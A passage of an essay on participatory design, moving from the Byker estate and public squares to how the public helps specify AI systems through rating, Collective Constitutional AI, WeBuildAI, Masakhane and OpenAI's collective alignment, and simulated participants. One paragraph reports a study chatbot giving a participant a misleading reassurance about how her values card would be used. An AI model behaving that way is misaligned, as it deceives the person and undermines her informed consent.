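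Accounts disagree about how many of Byker's original residents got homes in the new estate. Historic England's *Byker-Avondale Road* (2007), the official listing for part of the estate, gives 40 per cent and calls this exceptional, but doesn't state how many original residents there were. Wikipedia's article *Byker Wall* gives fewer than 20 per cent. Glynn says only that a minority of the 12,000 people still living there in 1968 got homes in the new scheme, and that people from elsewhere occupied almost half of it. Watson and Fisch put the population in the late 1960s at about 20,000.

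Sitelines' *Byker Redevelopment (Byker Wall Estate)*, an entry in the city's historical record, lists 2,010 new homes. At a rough estimate of three people per home, the estate held about 6,000. If slightly more than half of them, say 3,200, came from old Byker, the council had rehoused about 27 per cent of the old population if it was 12,000, or 16 per cent if it was 20,000. For 40 per cent of the 12,000 to have stayed, the estate would have needed about 9,000 residents. The planners originally hoped to house that many, but this would have meant four or five people in every home, including the many flats meant for households without children. The true figure was probably nearer a quarter than 40 per cent, and on any of these estimates most people had to leave.

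Families left Byker after years of uncertainty, although the New Statesman reports that the architects worked unusually hard to keep people there and that many families have stayed for generations. Erskine wanted to demolish only about 250 homes at a time, so that new ones would be ready for the people moving out, but building fell behind. Peter Malpass, who studied the redevelopment in the 1970s, blamed the council for giving low priority to keeping the community together. People who visited the architects' office mostly wanted to know when and where they would get a new home, which the council decided. Tony Hills, who worked there as community development officer, praised the consultation in 1974 but said it was "not participation".

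The newcomers may still have got a good place to live. The Academy of Urbanism's *Candidate*, an admiring profile of Byker, says that after £28.5 million of improvements residents widely value the estate. Newcomers can enjoy its gardens and sunny balconies without having spent any evenings planning them. But like Oregon's later students, they arrived too late to take part in the design.

### People who cannot come

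Future residents are absent from most planning meetings. In Massachusetts, the people who would have moved into the proposed flats often lived outside the town, so they received no letter and had no vote there. Adults usually decide whether children may come. Very ill people may be unable to sit through a meeting, or may need their remaining strength for more important things.

Someone else can sometimes speak for people who do not take part, as healthy schoolchildren did for sick ones in Bratteteig and Wagner's project. But stand-ins make mistakes, even when they know the person well. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed studies that asked patients' chosen representatives or close relatives to predict which treatments the patients would want. The predictions were right about 68 per cent of the time. Design decisions may be less serious than medical ones, but there is little reason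 to expect a stranger to predict someone's preferences better than a representative or relative would.

Even a perfect stand-in couldn't give an absent person the value of taking part in the design process. If a daughter argues for a handrail that her bedridden father would have wanted, he may get the handrail, but she used her judgement and won the argument. He might be glad that she spoke for him, which is a small form of recognition. A good result matters even more for people who can't take part, because it is nearly all they will get from the process.

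### People who would rather have the service

Others could take part but don't want to. In the 1990s, Zwarteveen and Neupane studied an irrigation scheme in Nepal where very few women took part in the organisation that ran it. Women who farmed there still got water. Because they stayed outside the organisation, they could take more than their share and contribute less labour than the rules required. Joining would have given them a say in the rules but also a duty to obey them, so it isn't clear that they would have been better off.

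Turner's freedom not to build extends to not attending meetings. A resident who would rather leave the design of the square to an architect has made a reasonable choice that organisers don't need to correct. Attendance figures can't show how many people are like her, because they don't separate residents who chose to do something else from those who had to work. One way to find out is to pay people to attend, provide childcare and hold some meetings on Saturday mornings. If many more residents then come, practical obstacles had probably kept them away. If they still don't, they may prefer to leave the design to others.

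An invitation to help design a public square does not compensate people who dislike meetings if the square turns out worse. They would not have enjoyed the process, so the chance to take part is unlikely to reconcile them to the result.

### How much worse a result others should accept

In the worked example, the 3 that a resident gained from taking part outweighed a loss of 2 in the quality of the square. Now suppose that *n* people take part out of *N* whom the result affects. Let *p* be what taking part is worth to each participant, after subtracting her costs, and *d* the loss in quality to each person. If we simply add up everyone's gains and losses, the shared process comes out ahead only when

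*n* × *p* > *N* × *d*, or *d* < (*n*/*N*) × *p*.

If 30 people out of 6,000 take part, their gains total 90, while a loss of 2 for each of the 6,000 totals 12,000. The table shows the largest loss that the gains could cover in several cases. The values of taking part are invented, but the Indonesian attendance figures are Olken's averages.

| Case | People affected | People taking part | Worth to each | Largest loss per person |
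|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents design a square | 6,000 | 30 | 3 | 0.015 |
| An Indonesian village holds a meeting | 2,200 | 48 | 3 | 0.07 |
| The village holds a vote | 2,200 | 807 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| A family designs its own house | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

A family can reasonably accept a much worse house for the sake of designing it, as long as the defects don't affect the neighbours. This is partly why self-build housing is an attractive example of participatory design, while the participatory design of a public square is harder to defend. Voting also does surprisingly well, because a small benefit to each of 807 people can add up to more than a large benefit to each of 48. For something that millions use, such as an AI system, the benefit to a few dozen enthusiastic participants would hardly affect the total.

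Adding up gains and losses ignores who gains and who loses, which is one reason to want a stricter limit. A strict rule would let a council choose the residents' design only if it left non-participants no worse off than they would be under the best plan the council could otherwise have built. Non-participants never agreed to give up anything for their neighbours' enjoyment, and if Massachusetts is typical, those neighbours are also more likely to own their homes. Without the rule, a tenant who works evenings could lose part of her square so that people with more free time could enjoy designing it. The rule would also stop officials from excusing a bad building on the grounds that participants enjoyed the workshops.

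We often let a few people enjoy something that slightly inconveniences everyone else. A marathon closes roads to people who have no interest in running, and allotments take up land that could be a park. A strict rule against this would also stop a school from letting its pupils design a mural if a professional would have painted a better one. The rule would be very hard to apply, because it requires comparing the residents' plan with a better one that usually doesn't exist. The architect who would have drawn the better plan is the person most able to say how good it would have been, so the rule could let her veto anything the residents proposed.

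Non-participants also have less to complain about if they get a turn later. With 30 places per project and 6,000 people, giving everyone a turn would take 200 projects, so promising one would mean little. Alexander's plan for about 1,000 small projects a year at Oregon could have given people a turn sooner. If each project had involved six people, there would have been 6,000 places a year on a campus of 20,000, enough for everyone to have a turn in just over three years.

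The strict rule seems right for things that people need and can't avoid, such as whether a wheelchair can cross the square, whether the square floods, and how much it adds to their rent. The pleasure of thirty participants can't justify steps without a ramp. The rule seems too strict for the look of the benches or the choice of trees, where a community could reasonably accept a slightly worse result if people had a real chance to take part and the same few didn't do the designing every time.

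A council could also ask the people who would bear the loss. If the residents' plan and an architect's alternative both met the requirements for access, drainage and cost, the whole neighbourhood could vote between them. The council would have to pay for a second plan, but voting would take most people about ten minutes, including those who had no wish to design anything. Children and future residents would still have no vote, which is a good reason to choose movable benches.

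## Ways of taking part in specifying an AI system

Residents can vote between two plans for a neighbourhood square because they can see from the drawings where the steps would go. Nobody can tell in the same way, from an AI system's training data and ratings, how it will answer a particular question. The public could take part at several points in specifying a system, and people who have a real say at one point may have none at the others.

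The methods are easier to compare if we ask who frames the question that people answer, who proposes the answers, who decides between them, and who can revise the decision later. Revision matters more for chatbots than for public squares because a flight of steps stays in place for decades, while developers often replace their models within months. What people agreed on for the old model carries over only if the developer wants it to.

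### Rating a model's answers

People outside the research staff have influenced chatbots mostly by rating their answers. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described the method in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In outline, it works like this:

1. The developer collects prompts, such as questions and requests from users.
2. The model writes several answers to each prompt.
3. A rater ranks the answers, following the developer's written instructions.
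4. The developer trains another model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a rater would prefer.
5. The developer adjusts the original model so that it writes answers to which the reward model gives high scores.

The reward model gives each answer a score *r* and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Suppose three out of four raters prefer a blunt answer, A, to a gentle one, B. The reward model fits their choices best if A scores about 1.1 more than B, which gives a 0.75 probability that a rater prefers A. The fourth rater's choice narrows the gap, but A still scores higher, so training pushes the model towards blunt answers. If she preferred the gentle answer because the user had just lost his job, the scores don't record that reason. Such disagreements are common. The approximately 40 contractors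 who rated answers for InstructGPT agreed with one another roughly 73 per cent of the time.

The developer chooses the prompts and writes the instructions, and the model proposes the answers. A rater decides only which answer is better, and she may be applying someone else's standard when she does. In 2024 OpenAI published the first Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. *Introducing the Model Spec* describes it as intended partly to guide the "AI trainers" involved in this kind of training. A trainer who follows it closely is reporting OpenAI's values as much as her own. Rating is a form of elicitation, like the questionnaire about benches, though raters are usually paid.

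Developers have since found ways to use fewer human ratings. In 2022, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, introduced a method called Constitutional AI. According to Fortune (2026), the model uses written principles to critique and revise its own answers during training, so the company doesn't depend only on human feedback. This gives more influence to whoever writes the principles.

### Writing and voting on principles

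In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a set of principles for an AI system, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. The set was an alternative to Anthropic's early principles, which its staff had drawn from sources that included the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

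Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. The organisers supplied some example statements, and participants then contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. Polis sorts voters into groups that tend to vote alike, and it measures consensus on a statement by multiplying the shares of each group that agree with it. If 95 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other agree, the statement scores 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475. A statement that 70 per cent of each group supports scores 0.49 and ranks higher, although it has fewer supporters overall if the groups are the same size.

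The researchers removed duplicates and statements they judged unusable, merged similar ones and reworded the rest for training. A statement that the AI should be accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities became an instruction to choose whichever response best fitted that description. Anthropic then trained two small versions of Claude, one on the public's principles and one on the company's own. They did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the version trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

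Participants proposed principles in their own words, so this was more than a survey. But the organisers framed the exercise, the researchers decided the final wording, and only Anthropic could decide whether to use it. In March 2024 the company said it had added a principle on disability rights from the project to the constitution for Claude 3, a publicly released model.

### Building a decision rule, or a whole system

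People can have more say when an AI system makes only one kind of decision. In WeBuildAI (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh whose volunteers take surplus food from shops to organisations that feed people. The decision is where to send each load. A nearby pantry saves the volunteer a long drive, but a more distant one may serve poorer people or have gone weeks without a delivery.

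Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each helped build a model of how they would decide who receives a donation. They compared pairs of imaginary recipients, and a computer inferred a rule from their choices. They also wrote their own scoring rules, then chose whichever represented them better, the inferred rule or their own. When a new donation arrives, each person's model ranks the possible recipients, and the system turns the ranks into points.

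Suppose there are three possible recipients, with 2 points for first place, 1 for second and none for third. Two people's models rank a nearby pantry first and a school second. Two others rank the school first and the pantry last. The pantry gets 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 4 points and the school gets 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6, so the system recommends the school, whereas counting only first choices would have produced a tie.

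Lee and colleagues report that the combined rule distributed food more fairly than past practice, and that building it helped the charity notice inconsistencies in its own decisions. Unlike the InstructGPT raters, the participants could inspect the models that represented them. The researchers still chose the method of counting points, which determined where the food went in the example.

It is hard to do the same for a chatbot, because nobody can list its possible answers in advance and rank them. Ariel Procaccia, one of the WeBuildAI researchers, later worked on a partial solution, in which a language model writes statements and a voting method picks a set that represents people's views fairly.

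Members of Masakhane, a network of African researchers and volunteers that began in 2019, went further and built systems themselves. Commercial translation software served most African languages badly or not at all. Wilhelmina Nekoto and colleagues reported in 2020 on the network's translation systems for more than 30 of these languages. Contributors with no formal training in the field could help to collect texts, train models from shared code or judge translations into a language they spoke. Members defined the problem, did the work and could change the results. They still depended on available translated text, and for many languages the largest collection came from the Jehovah's Witnesses.

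Masakhane's members went on to build datasets for other tasks, such as finding the names of people and places in text in ten African languages. Large companies also entered the field, and in 2022 Meta released a single model that translates 200 languages, dozens of them African. A Yoruba speaker may now get a usable translation from either source, much as the two towns got the same square, but Masakhane's members can decide what to fix next.

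### Tools for one workplace or community

Recent work in participatory design has mostly covered systems with a definite group of users. In *Participatory AI*, Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) apply the Scandinavian tradition to AI through five cases they knew firsthand. One of those colleagues, Susanne Bødker, had worked on UTOPIA.

Millions of Wikipedia articles have no links leading to them and so get few readers. After discussions with editors, researchers built Wikinsert, a browser extension that colours the sentences where a link might fit, rather than an AI tool that would add the links automatically. The editor decides whether to add the link, rewrite the sentence or ignore the suggestion. Editors also helped define what counted as a good suggestion. Elmqvist and colleagues describe this as the community choosing assistance over automation. That may overstate the community's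 role, since only five editors tested the tool and all of them had already been involved in AI work on Wikipedia. But the choice fits the Wikimedia movement's wider policy and leaves editors the work that takes judgement.

Workers who check the quality of bricks at LEGO had a say in fewer decisions. Their workshops with designers showed that pieces that look nearly the same from either side were a main source of measuring errors. The workers rejected augmented-reality glasses, and the team eventually put a display in the surface of the worktable. The researchers alone chose the AI methods. Similarly, a weather-forecasting company redesigned its maps after workshops with farmers, who distrusted its blurry images showing probability, but it kept ownership of the weather stations and the data.

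In a high-school project, pupils trained a language model by labelling the sentiment of sentences from Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales. The class first discussed how people wrote when the tales appeared and what should count as a sad sentence, then tested the model and went back to the labels. Paid raters do the same kind of labelling, but if they disagree with their instructions, they can usually only follow them or leave. The pupils shared in the design because they could change what the labels meant.

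In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues looked at what users might do after a model's release. Twelve researchers who use chatbots in their work kept diaries of exchanges that went wrong, then met in four workshops. One researcher had asked for publications on movements against slavery and got mostly American ones. Another got ethically dubious advice about research with people in mental-health crises. The groups worked out which of their values, such as research integrity, these answers threatened and imagined ways to respond.

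Participants' ideas included a world map showing where an answer's material came from, with a compass for pointing the model elsewhere, and sliders for trading one value against another. One participant wanted a button with a profane name for telling the chatbot to be quiet. Several thought not using the model at all could be the right response, and one suggested a daily limit.

The participants chose which failures to discuss and proposed the remedies, but nobody built any of them. A slider, if built, would change only what its own user gets. If a researcher moved the compass away from the United States, her own reading list would change, but the next person to ask would still get the American one. Arzberger and colleagues report a few ideas for acting collectively, including a shared library of prompts, though these would not give users a say over the defaults that everyone else starts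 with.

### From one person's opinion to a trained model

OpenAI has asked the public about those defaults. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. A further exercise followed in August 2025, again with about 1,000 people, living in 19 countries. It drew on OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) method, which can be traced with an invented participant, a teacher in Nairobi:

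1. OpenAI's researchers choose a prompt on which people might reasonably disagree. Suppose a user wants a persuasive speech for someone running for mayor.
2. The researchers generate four answers, including one from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and three meant to cover different realistic opinions. One answer might be the speech and another a refusal.
3. The teacher ranks the speech first. She writes that the chatbot should help any candidate's supporters, as long as it treats them all alike. She also scores some criteria that OpenAI has prepared and adds her own.

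The teacher's part ends here. She may do the same for up to 20 prompts, but everything that happens to her opinion afterwards is up to OpenAI:

4. Another model, the Model Spec Ranker, ranks the same four answers according to the current Spec.
5. Where its rankings differ most from people's, a researcher or an AI model drafts a change to the Spec.
6. OpenAI tests the draft. It checks whether the Ranker agrees with people more often under the new wording, or whether people's written reasons support the change.
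7. Staff review the draft alongside safety policy, product plans and risks that a single conversation wouldn't reveal.
8. If they accept it, OpenAI changes the Spec and trains later models towards it.

The October 2025 edition of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whichever politician or party it concerns, as long as it doesn't exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. The teacher would probably be pleased with this, but she had ranked answers about one speech, and other people turned opinions like hers into a general rule. The same section would not let the chatbot write a letter aimed at the farmers in her district, even if she wanted one. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

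The last step, from the text to the system's behaviour, is also uncertain. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that training may lag behind the text, can teach behaviour that conflicts with it and never covers every case. A building can also differ from the architect's drawing, but residents can see a misplaced wall more easily than users can see where an AI system departs from its specification.

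### Whether public input changed the rules

On average, people agreed with the Ranker about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI takes this as broad support for the Spec, though it notes that the Ranker had already learned from data on human preferences. Some of the agreement may therefore come from earlier raters and not from the Spec.

Where people disagreed with the Spec, OpenAI distinguished clarifications, which fit its existing principles, from changes to those principles. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary of the exercise, the wording on political content was a clarification. Many participants also wanted the Spec to allow political content tailored to particular people and erotica for adults. OpenAI refused the first because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale, and deferred the second for more research. In these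 examples, public input changed the text only where it fit principles OpenAI already held.

OpenAI had a fair reason for refusing to allow tailored political content. Someone who ranks four answers to one user can't see what would happen if a campaign sent a different letter to each of a million voters. OpenAI also disclosed that it had turned some proposals down, which it would have had little reason to do if the consultation were a sham. Still, the participants were only at consultation, the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder of participation.

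Under OpenAI's usual procedure, members of the public can suggest changes to its Model Spec but have no part in approving them. OpenAI explains that anyone who works there can propose changes, and that staff from several departments approve the final version. It says that public feedback has led to many changes since 2024. Anyone may also copy the Spec.

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Its title page credits many other contributors, including several Claude models. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, counted fifteen outside reviewers in the acknowledgements, two of them Catholic clergy. Anthropic says that publishing the document lets people give useful feedback, and that Claude uses the document to construct many kinds of training data.

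The constitution's new form may make it harder for the public to take part. People can easily vote on a list of one-sentence principles or add their own. But the constitution runs to more than 35,000 tokens, or fragments of words, and explains its reasons at length, so a participant would have to fit any addition into an existing argument. Anthropic lets anyone rewrite and publish the text, but that doesn't oblige the company to train Claude on the result. According to Lawfare, how much the constitution matters will depend partly on which outsiders may help shape it.

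Public bodies have powers that these participants lack. In 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry brought together about 450 citizens online to discuss fraudulent advertising, including adverts with AI imitations of famous people. The legislature passed a law that year requiring platforms to verify advertisers. In 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts had drafted with comments from about a thousand organisations and individuals. Both processes dealt with what companies must do, but not with how a chatbot should answer a request for a campaign speech.

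### Which methods are shared design

The table applies the four questions to the main methods.

| Method | Who frames the question | Who proposes | Who decides | Who can revise later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating answers | Developer | The model | Rater, for one set of answers; developer, for the system | Developer |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | Mostly participants | Participants vote; researchers select and reword | Anthropic |
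| WeBuildAI | Researchers, after talking to stakeholders | Each stakeholder, by building a model | The combined models recommend; the charity acts | The charity and the researchers |
| Masakhane | Members | Members | Members | Members |
| OpenAI's 2025 survey | OpenAI | OpenAI's staff and models | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Wikinsert | Researchers and editors | Researchers and editors | Editors, one edit at a time | Researchers, with feedback from editors |
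| Diary workshops | Participants, on a topic the researchers set | Participants | Nobody, since the ideas stayed on paper | Nobody |

Rating answers and OpenAI's survey are both forms of elicitation. Survey participants could explain their answers, so OpenAI learned more than it would have from a ranking, but OpenAI did the designing. Masakhane is shared design throughout. Collective Constitutional AI is shared design while people write and vote on statements, but it becomes elicitation when researchers use the votes to write their own text.

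WeBuildAI is harder to classify because participants compared imaginary food pantries, which is elicitation, but also wrote rules, chose between models and helped decide how much weight each group should have. A volunteer who notices that her model leaves out travel time and corrects it is doing design. The diary workshops were also shared design, though only of ideas.

Elicitation is still useful. A developer who wants to know whether Kenyans find an answer insulting should ask many Kenyans, and it may learn more from a quick survey than from a year of meetings with six people. Elicitation becomes misleading only when the developer says that the people it asked designed the rules. What participants gain from each method is a separate question.

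### Unpaid work and display

Mona Sloane and colleagues (2020) object that much of what developers call participation is labour. People improve AI systems when they label images, correct a translation or click on traffic lights to prove that they are human, often without being paid or knowing what the work is for. Sloane and colleagues distinguish this participation as work from participation as consultation and participation as justice, the last of which requires lasting relationships and a shift in power. They warn of "participation-washing", in which a company presents its workshops as proof that a product is fair.

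It would be odd to call someone exploited if she earns a decent wage for ranking answers and knows what she is helping to build, but the wage gives her no more say over the model. Masakhane's volunteers may earn nothing and still control the results. Exploitation and lack of influence therefore need different remedies. Companies should pay the people whose work they use, and share decisions with the people whose approval they advertise.

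Some evidence supports the charge of display. Elmqvist and colleagues cite a review by Eric Corbett and colleagues, who applied Arnstein's ladder to recent projects and found that most informed or consulted people without giving them control. They also cite Fernando Delgado and colleagues, who reviewed published work and interviewed practitioners, and found that participation usually started after developers had made the main technical decisions. Those developers resemble the council that held its workshops after choosing a plan, though a developer that involves people late isn't deceiving anyone if it admits what it has already decided.

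### Models for everyone

Harini Suresh and colleagues (2024) argue that foundation models limit participation even when developers sincerely want it. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other people adapt for particular uses. The same model may end up in a hospital, a newsroom and a toy, so it is unclear whom to invite when training starts, and the people who come can't discuss uses that nobody has thought of yet. Suresh and colleagues suggest working at a level between the foundation model and its particular uses, where people in a field such as health care or journalism would share data, standards and oversight for the systems built for that field.

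Elmqvist and colleagues largely agree. They write that training foundation models involves barriers of money and scale that "no community-based process can realistically overcome", so they concentrate on systems that people build on top of these models. Even in those systems, they found that researchers typically made the main technical choices, such as how to train the model. The pupils who labelled the fairy tales were a partial exception.

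The public's possible influence seems more limited over some parts of a specification than over others. No neighbourhood group could afford to train a large model, but lack of money doesn't prevent the public from deciding the wording of a sentence in OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI could put two versions of a clause to a representative panel, give its members a few weekends and expert witnesses, and promise to adopt the version they chose. The obstacle is that sharing power in this way would mean losing some control and perhaps having to adopt a clause OpenAI disliked.

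A panel could not settle every disagreement, because people in different countries may want different things from the same chatbot. OpenAI suggests that there could eventually be several sets of defaults. This would help with disagreements about tone or how frankly a chatbot discusses sex, but much less with those about instructions for making weapons, since someone using the permissive version could harm their neighbours.

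### Himmelreich's case against "democratizing" AI

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich rejects the call for more public participation. He argues that the call lacks a good basis, because AI doesn't generally need the special justification that political power does. He also argues that participation duplicates the work of legislatures, courts and regulators, which already govern much of what AI does, and that it creates new injustices because it takes resources that people have unequally. In his view, the call concentrates on AI and overlooks wider moral concerns, and participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompted the call, such as biased decisions about loans or policing. He would rather make the public agencies that oversee AI more democratic.

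His point about resources is strong, and the Massachusetts hearings support it. Paying participants and choosing them by lot would help, but only a tiny share of a chatbot's users could ever serve on a panel.

Whether public participation would duplicate existing oversight depends on the decision. A government that uses software to decide who gets a benefit already answers to courts and voters, so a new citizens' panel might add little. But a company wrote the Model Spec's wording on campaign speeches, which affects people outside the company, and in many countries people would be alarmed if a legislature wrote it instead. Whether the company's role counts as political power is debatable, but a single company's rule about how a widely used chatbot discusses elections is closer to political power than a rule about how a music app picks songs.

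OpenAI's survey gives some support to Himmelreich's point about the narrowness of participation. OpenAI reports that participants judged each behaviour in isolation and did not weigh principles against one another. However, this could be a fault of the survey, as with the playground surveys that Arnstein criticised. People who spend an hour ranking answers will probably think about the answers, but if they had three months they might ask why the company wanted to write political speeches at all.

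Himmelreich is right that a workshop can't replace a law against discrimination. Someone refused a loan by a biased system needs a way to get the decision reversed, and inviting them to discuss the lender's principles instead would be insulting. Masakhane's members complained instead that nobody was building decent tools for their languages. A better regulator might eventually have made a company build them, but the members built the tools themselves without waiting.

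## What participants in AI design gain and whether they could be simulated

Researchers who involve people in designing AI systems usually report what those people wanted, and much less often what they gained. In *Designing Safe and Accountable GenAI as a Learning Companion*, Behmanush, Weber and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the gains. They worked with 20 women in Afghanistan who are banned from formal education, most of whom were teaching themselves online. In five video sessions of about three hours each, groups of four discussed what an AI learning companion should do for them and criticised four storyboards the researchers had prepared.

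The women wanted to use the companion without registering and to delete everything quickly, because relatives might see what they had been studying on a shared phone. They asked for lessons short enough to fit between household jobs. One said an existing AI tool had suggested building a dating app as a practice project, which could cause trouble in her family.

They filled in the same questionnaire before and after the session. One part measured agency, or how strongly they believed they could reach their goals, and the other measured how many workable routes to those goals they saw. The average agency score rose from 15.7 to 17.3, and the score for routes from 15.8 to 17.5. Behmanush and colleagues also report that aspirations rose from 31.5 to 34.8, but that score is the sum of the other two, so this is not a separate finding.

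The researchers describe no comparison group, and they warn readers not to take the rise as evidence of lasting change. They had drawn the 20 women at random from those who came to an introductory meeting, so they could fairly easily have given the questionnaire twice to some of the others. Without that comparison, we can't tell what designing added to three hours spent with women in the same position. The groups talked about freelance websites and job interviews, and a woman might see more routes to her goals simply because another had told her about one. That is a real benefit, but conversation alone could have provided it.

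Eighteen of the 20 participants said afterwards that they valued the chance to be heard, though the questionnaire had asked them whether they felt heard. Seven mentioned teamwork. The participants' higher agency scores don't show that they gained control over anything. The ban on their education remained, and the researchers decided how to turn their comments into design recommendations.

Behmanush and colleagues write that measurements of this kind remain rare in participatory design for educational AI. Davis and colleagues made much the same complaint about co-design in general, so the gap extends beyond AI.

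### Knowing enough to take part

Most people can criticise a drawing of a bench without training, but a teacher asked what an AI system should infer about her pupils may not know what it could infer, so she can only react to what the researchers show her. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Configuring AI for Exploratory Learning*, argue that participants need resources for reasoning about AI as well as chances to respond to a proposal.

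The researchers interviewed 15 educators in one Midwestern city about using AI to help pupils explore careers. They first asked about the educators' own practice and ideas, then showed them a five-minute video of possible uses. Finally, they gave the educators an online board where they could move, remove or add functions and draw where information should go. The researchers noted when each idea appeared, which let them distinguish the educators' own ideas from those the video had suggested.

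The educators often struggled to see what they could control beyond the uses of AI they already knew, or to break a general-purpose system into separate tasks. Starting from what a teacher would do with a piece of information helped. For example, if a pupil watches three videos about nursing, the system could infer that she wants to be a nurse, store that inference until next year and show it to her school counsellor. A teacher who learns to ask about each of these steps can use the skill again when her school buys other software.

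That gain is plausible, but Chen and colleagues studied what the educators wanted to configure and didn't set out to measure what the educators gained. The work on the board also took only about twenty minutes. The graphic workers in UTOPIA had far longer with their cardboard printer, and most already knew how to make up a newspaper page.

### Respect for people one never meets

An earlier study asked participants what they thought of one another. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, recruited 500 Americans, chosen to resemble the population in age, sex and politics, to help decide how a chatbot should answer difficult questions. Each participant picked one of three questions, such as what to tell a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The process then had three parts:

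1. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what she pays attention to when she makes such choices herself, and summarised this on a "values card".
2. She read three short stories, also written by GPT-4, in which someone moves from one participant's value to another's, and said whether the person had become wiser.
3. If most people who judged a move thought it made the person wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second.

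The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows, each tied to a kind of situation. A developer could use the graph to decide which value a chatbot should follow when it advises someone in distress, for instance.

Afterwards, 70.3 per cent of participants agreed that they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2 per cent that they had gained respect for the other participants. When they saw where their own value was in the graph, 89 per cent thought its place was fair. Two other groups, of 300 people each, used Polis instead and gave their process lower ratings. These figures are impressive for a process that took a median of 15 minutes, but the researchers asked participants only afterwards, so the finding about respect depends on people's own impression of how they had changed. Participants were also judging a map of values, because the researchers had not yet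 tested a chatbot trained on one.

One published interview makes the participants' satisfaction harder to interpret. A Christian woman began by writing that abortion was murder. After several questions, she described how scared she had been when she thought she was pregnant. The chatbot offered her a card saying that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She objected that this would encourage people to follow false religions. The chatbot replied that her card would not guide conversations with all users, which was misleading, since the study was collecting values for models that everyone would use. She accepted the card "only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her and ended the interview. The questions seem to have helped her think, but the chatbot reassured her when it should have answered her objection.

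The participants never met and knew one another only through cards and stories that GPT-4 had written. If GPT-4 had also invented the other 499 people, most participants would probably have reported the same respect for them.

### Simulated residents

Some researchers use simulated participants, which are AI models prompted or trained to answer as a particular person or group would. In *Large Language Model for Participatory Urban Planning*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,000 residents for each of two Beijing districts with real populations of about 85,000 and 73,000. They drew ages, education and family sizes from census figures, and gave some residents a sick relative or young children. Each simulated resident listed the facilities it needed most.

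A simulated planner then proposed uses, such as schools, clinics and parks, for 42 areas in each district that the researchers treated as vacant. In each neighbourhood, 50 simulated residents at a time discussed the plan for three rounds. The rest received a summary, and the planner revised the plan.

Zhou and colleagues report that the plans scored higher on residents' satisfaction than those produced by the other methods they tested, and higher than human experts' plans on access to services and on ecology. But they measured satisfaction by the needs that the simulated residents had listed, so a plan could score perfectly and still leave out something that every real family in the district wanted.

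Later writing treats this as an established kind of planning. *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (2025), a survey of the field, describes participatory planning as engaging residents and planners through AI agents. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) credits such simulations with making planning more inclusive and participatory. The simulations may make a plan more responsive to different needs, but no resident takes part in the framing, the proposals or the decisions.

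People have also suggested simulating participants outside city planning. Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, reviewed thirteen papers and three commercial products that proposed or tested replacing human participants in research or AI development. Fourteen of the sixteen mentioned speed or scale, eight mentioned more diverse data, and eight mentioned cost. One estimated that a model cost about a thirtieth as much as workers on a standard online platform. Six mentioned protecting people from harm, for example by not having them spend their days provoking a chatbot into writing something vile.

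### When the simulation is wrong

One objection is that simulated people don't answer as real people would. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this against a survey experiment in which 843 Americans said how much they supported affordable housing two miles from home and an eighth of a mile from home. The researchers gave eight language models profiles with a party and a housing situation, such as a Republican who rents, and asked them the same questions.

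The researchers wanted to know whether owners' support fell more than renters' when the housing was closer. They measured support on a scale from 1 to 4 and subtracted the renters' change from the owners', so if owners' support dropped by 0.5 and renters' by 0.2, the difference would be −0.3. The difference was −0.285 among the real respondents and −0.242 in the best model, which met the researchers' standard for a match. The other seven models did not meet it, and some produced a difference in the opposite direction.

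The best model was much less accurate about the people included in that average. It underestimated the difference among Republicans and overestimated it among independents. In a typical group, its answers varied about a tenth as much as people's. Its estimate also changed by 0.367 depending on whether the near or the far proposal came first, a change larger than the difference it was supposed to reproduce.

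This model might be good enough for a planner who wants only the average answer, but not for one preparing a design meeting. If real renters disagree about a building but nearly all the simulated ones give the same answer, the planner will arrive expecting little disagreement. The minority who object may also have noticed a problem, like the resident who wrote that the north corner of the square would flood.

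The eight models were small and some years behind the best available in 2026, so the study doesn't show what a leading model could do. Cai and colleagues also cite recent research in which models predicted the average results of many experiments, though they tended to exaggerate the size of the effects. Those predictions were better than the faults Agnew and colleagues listed in 2024 might have suggested, which included invented facts, outdated attitudes and a poor grasp of minority opinions. Some of those faults persist. For example, the AI tool that suggested a dating app to a woman in Afghanistan would have been a poor choice to simulate her in a workshop.

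### A perfect prediction

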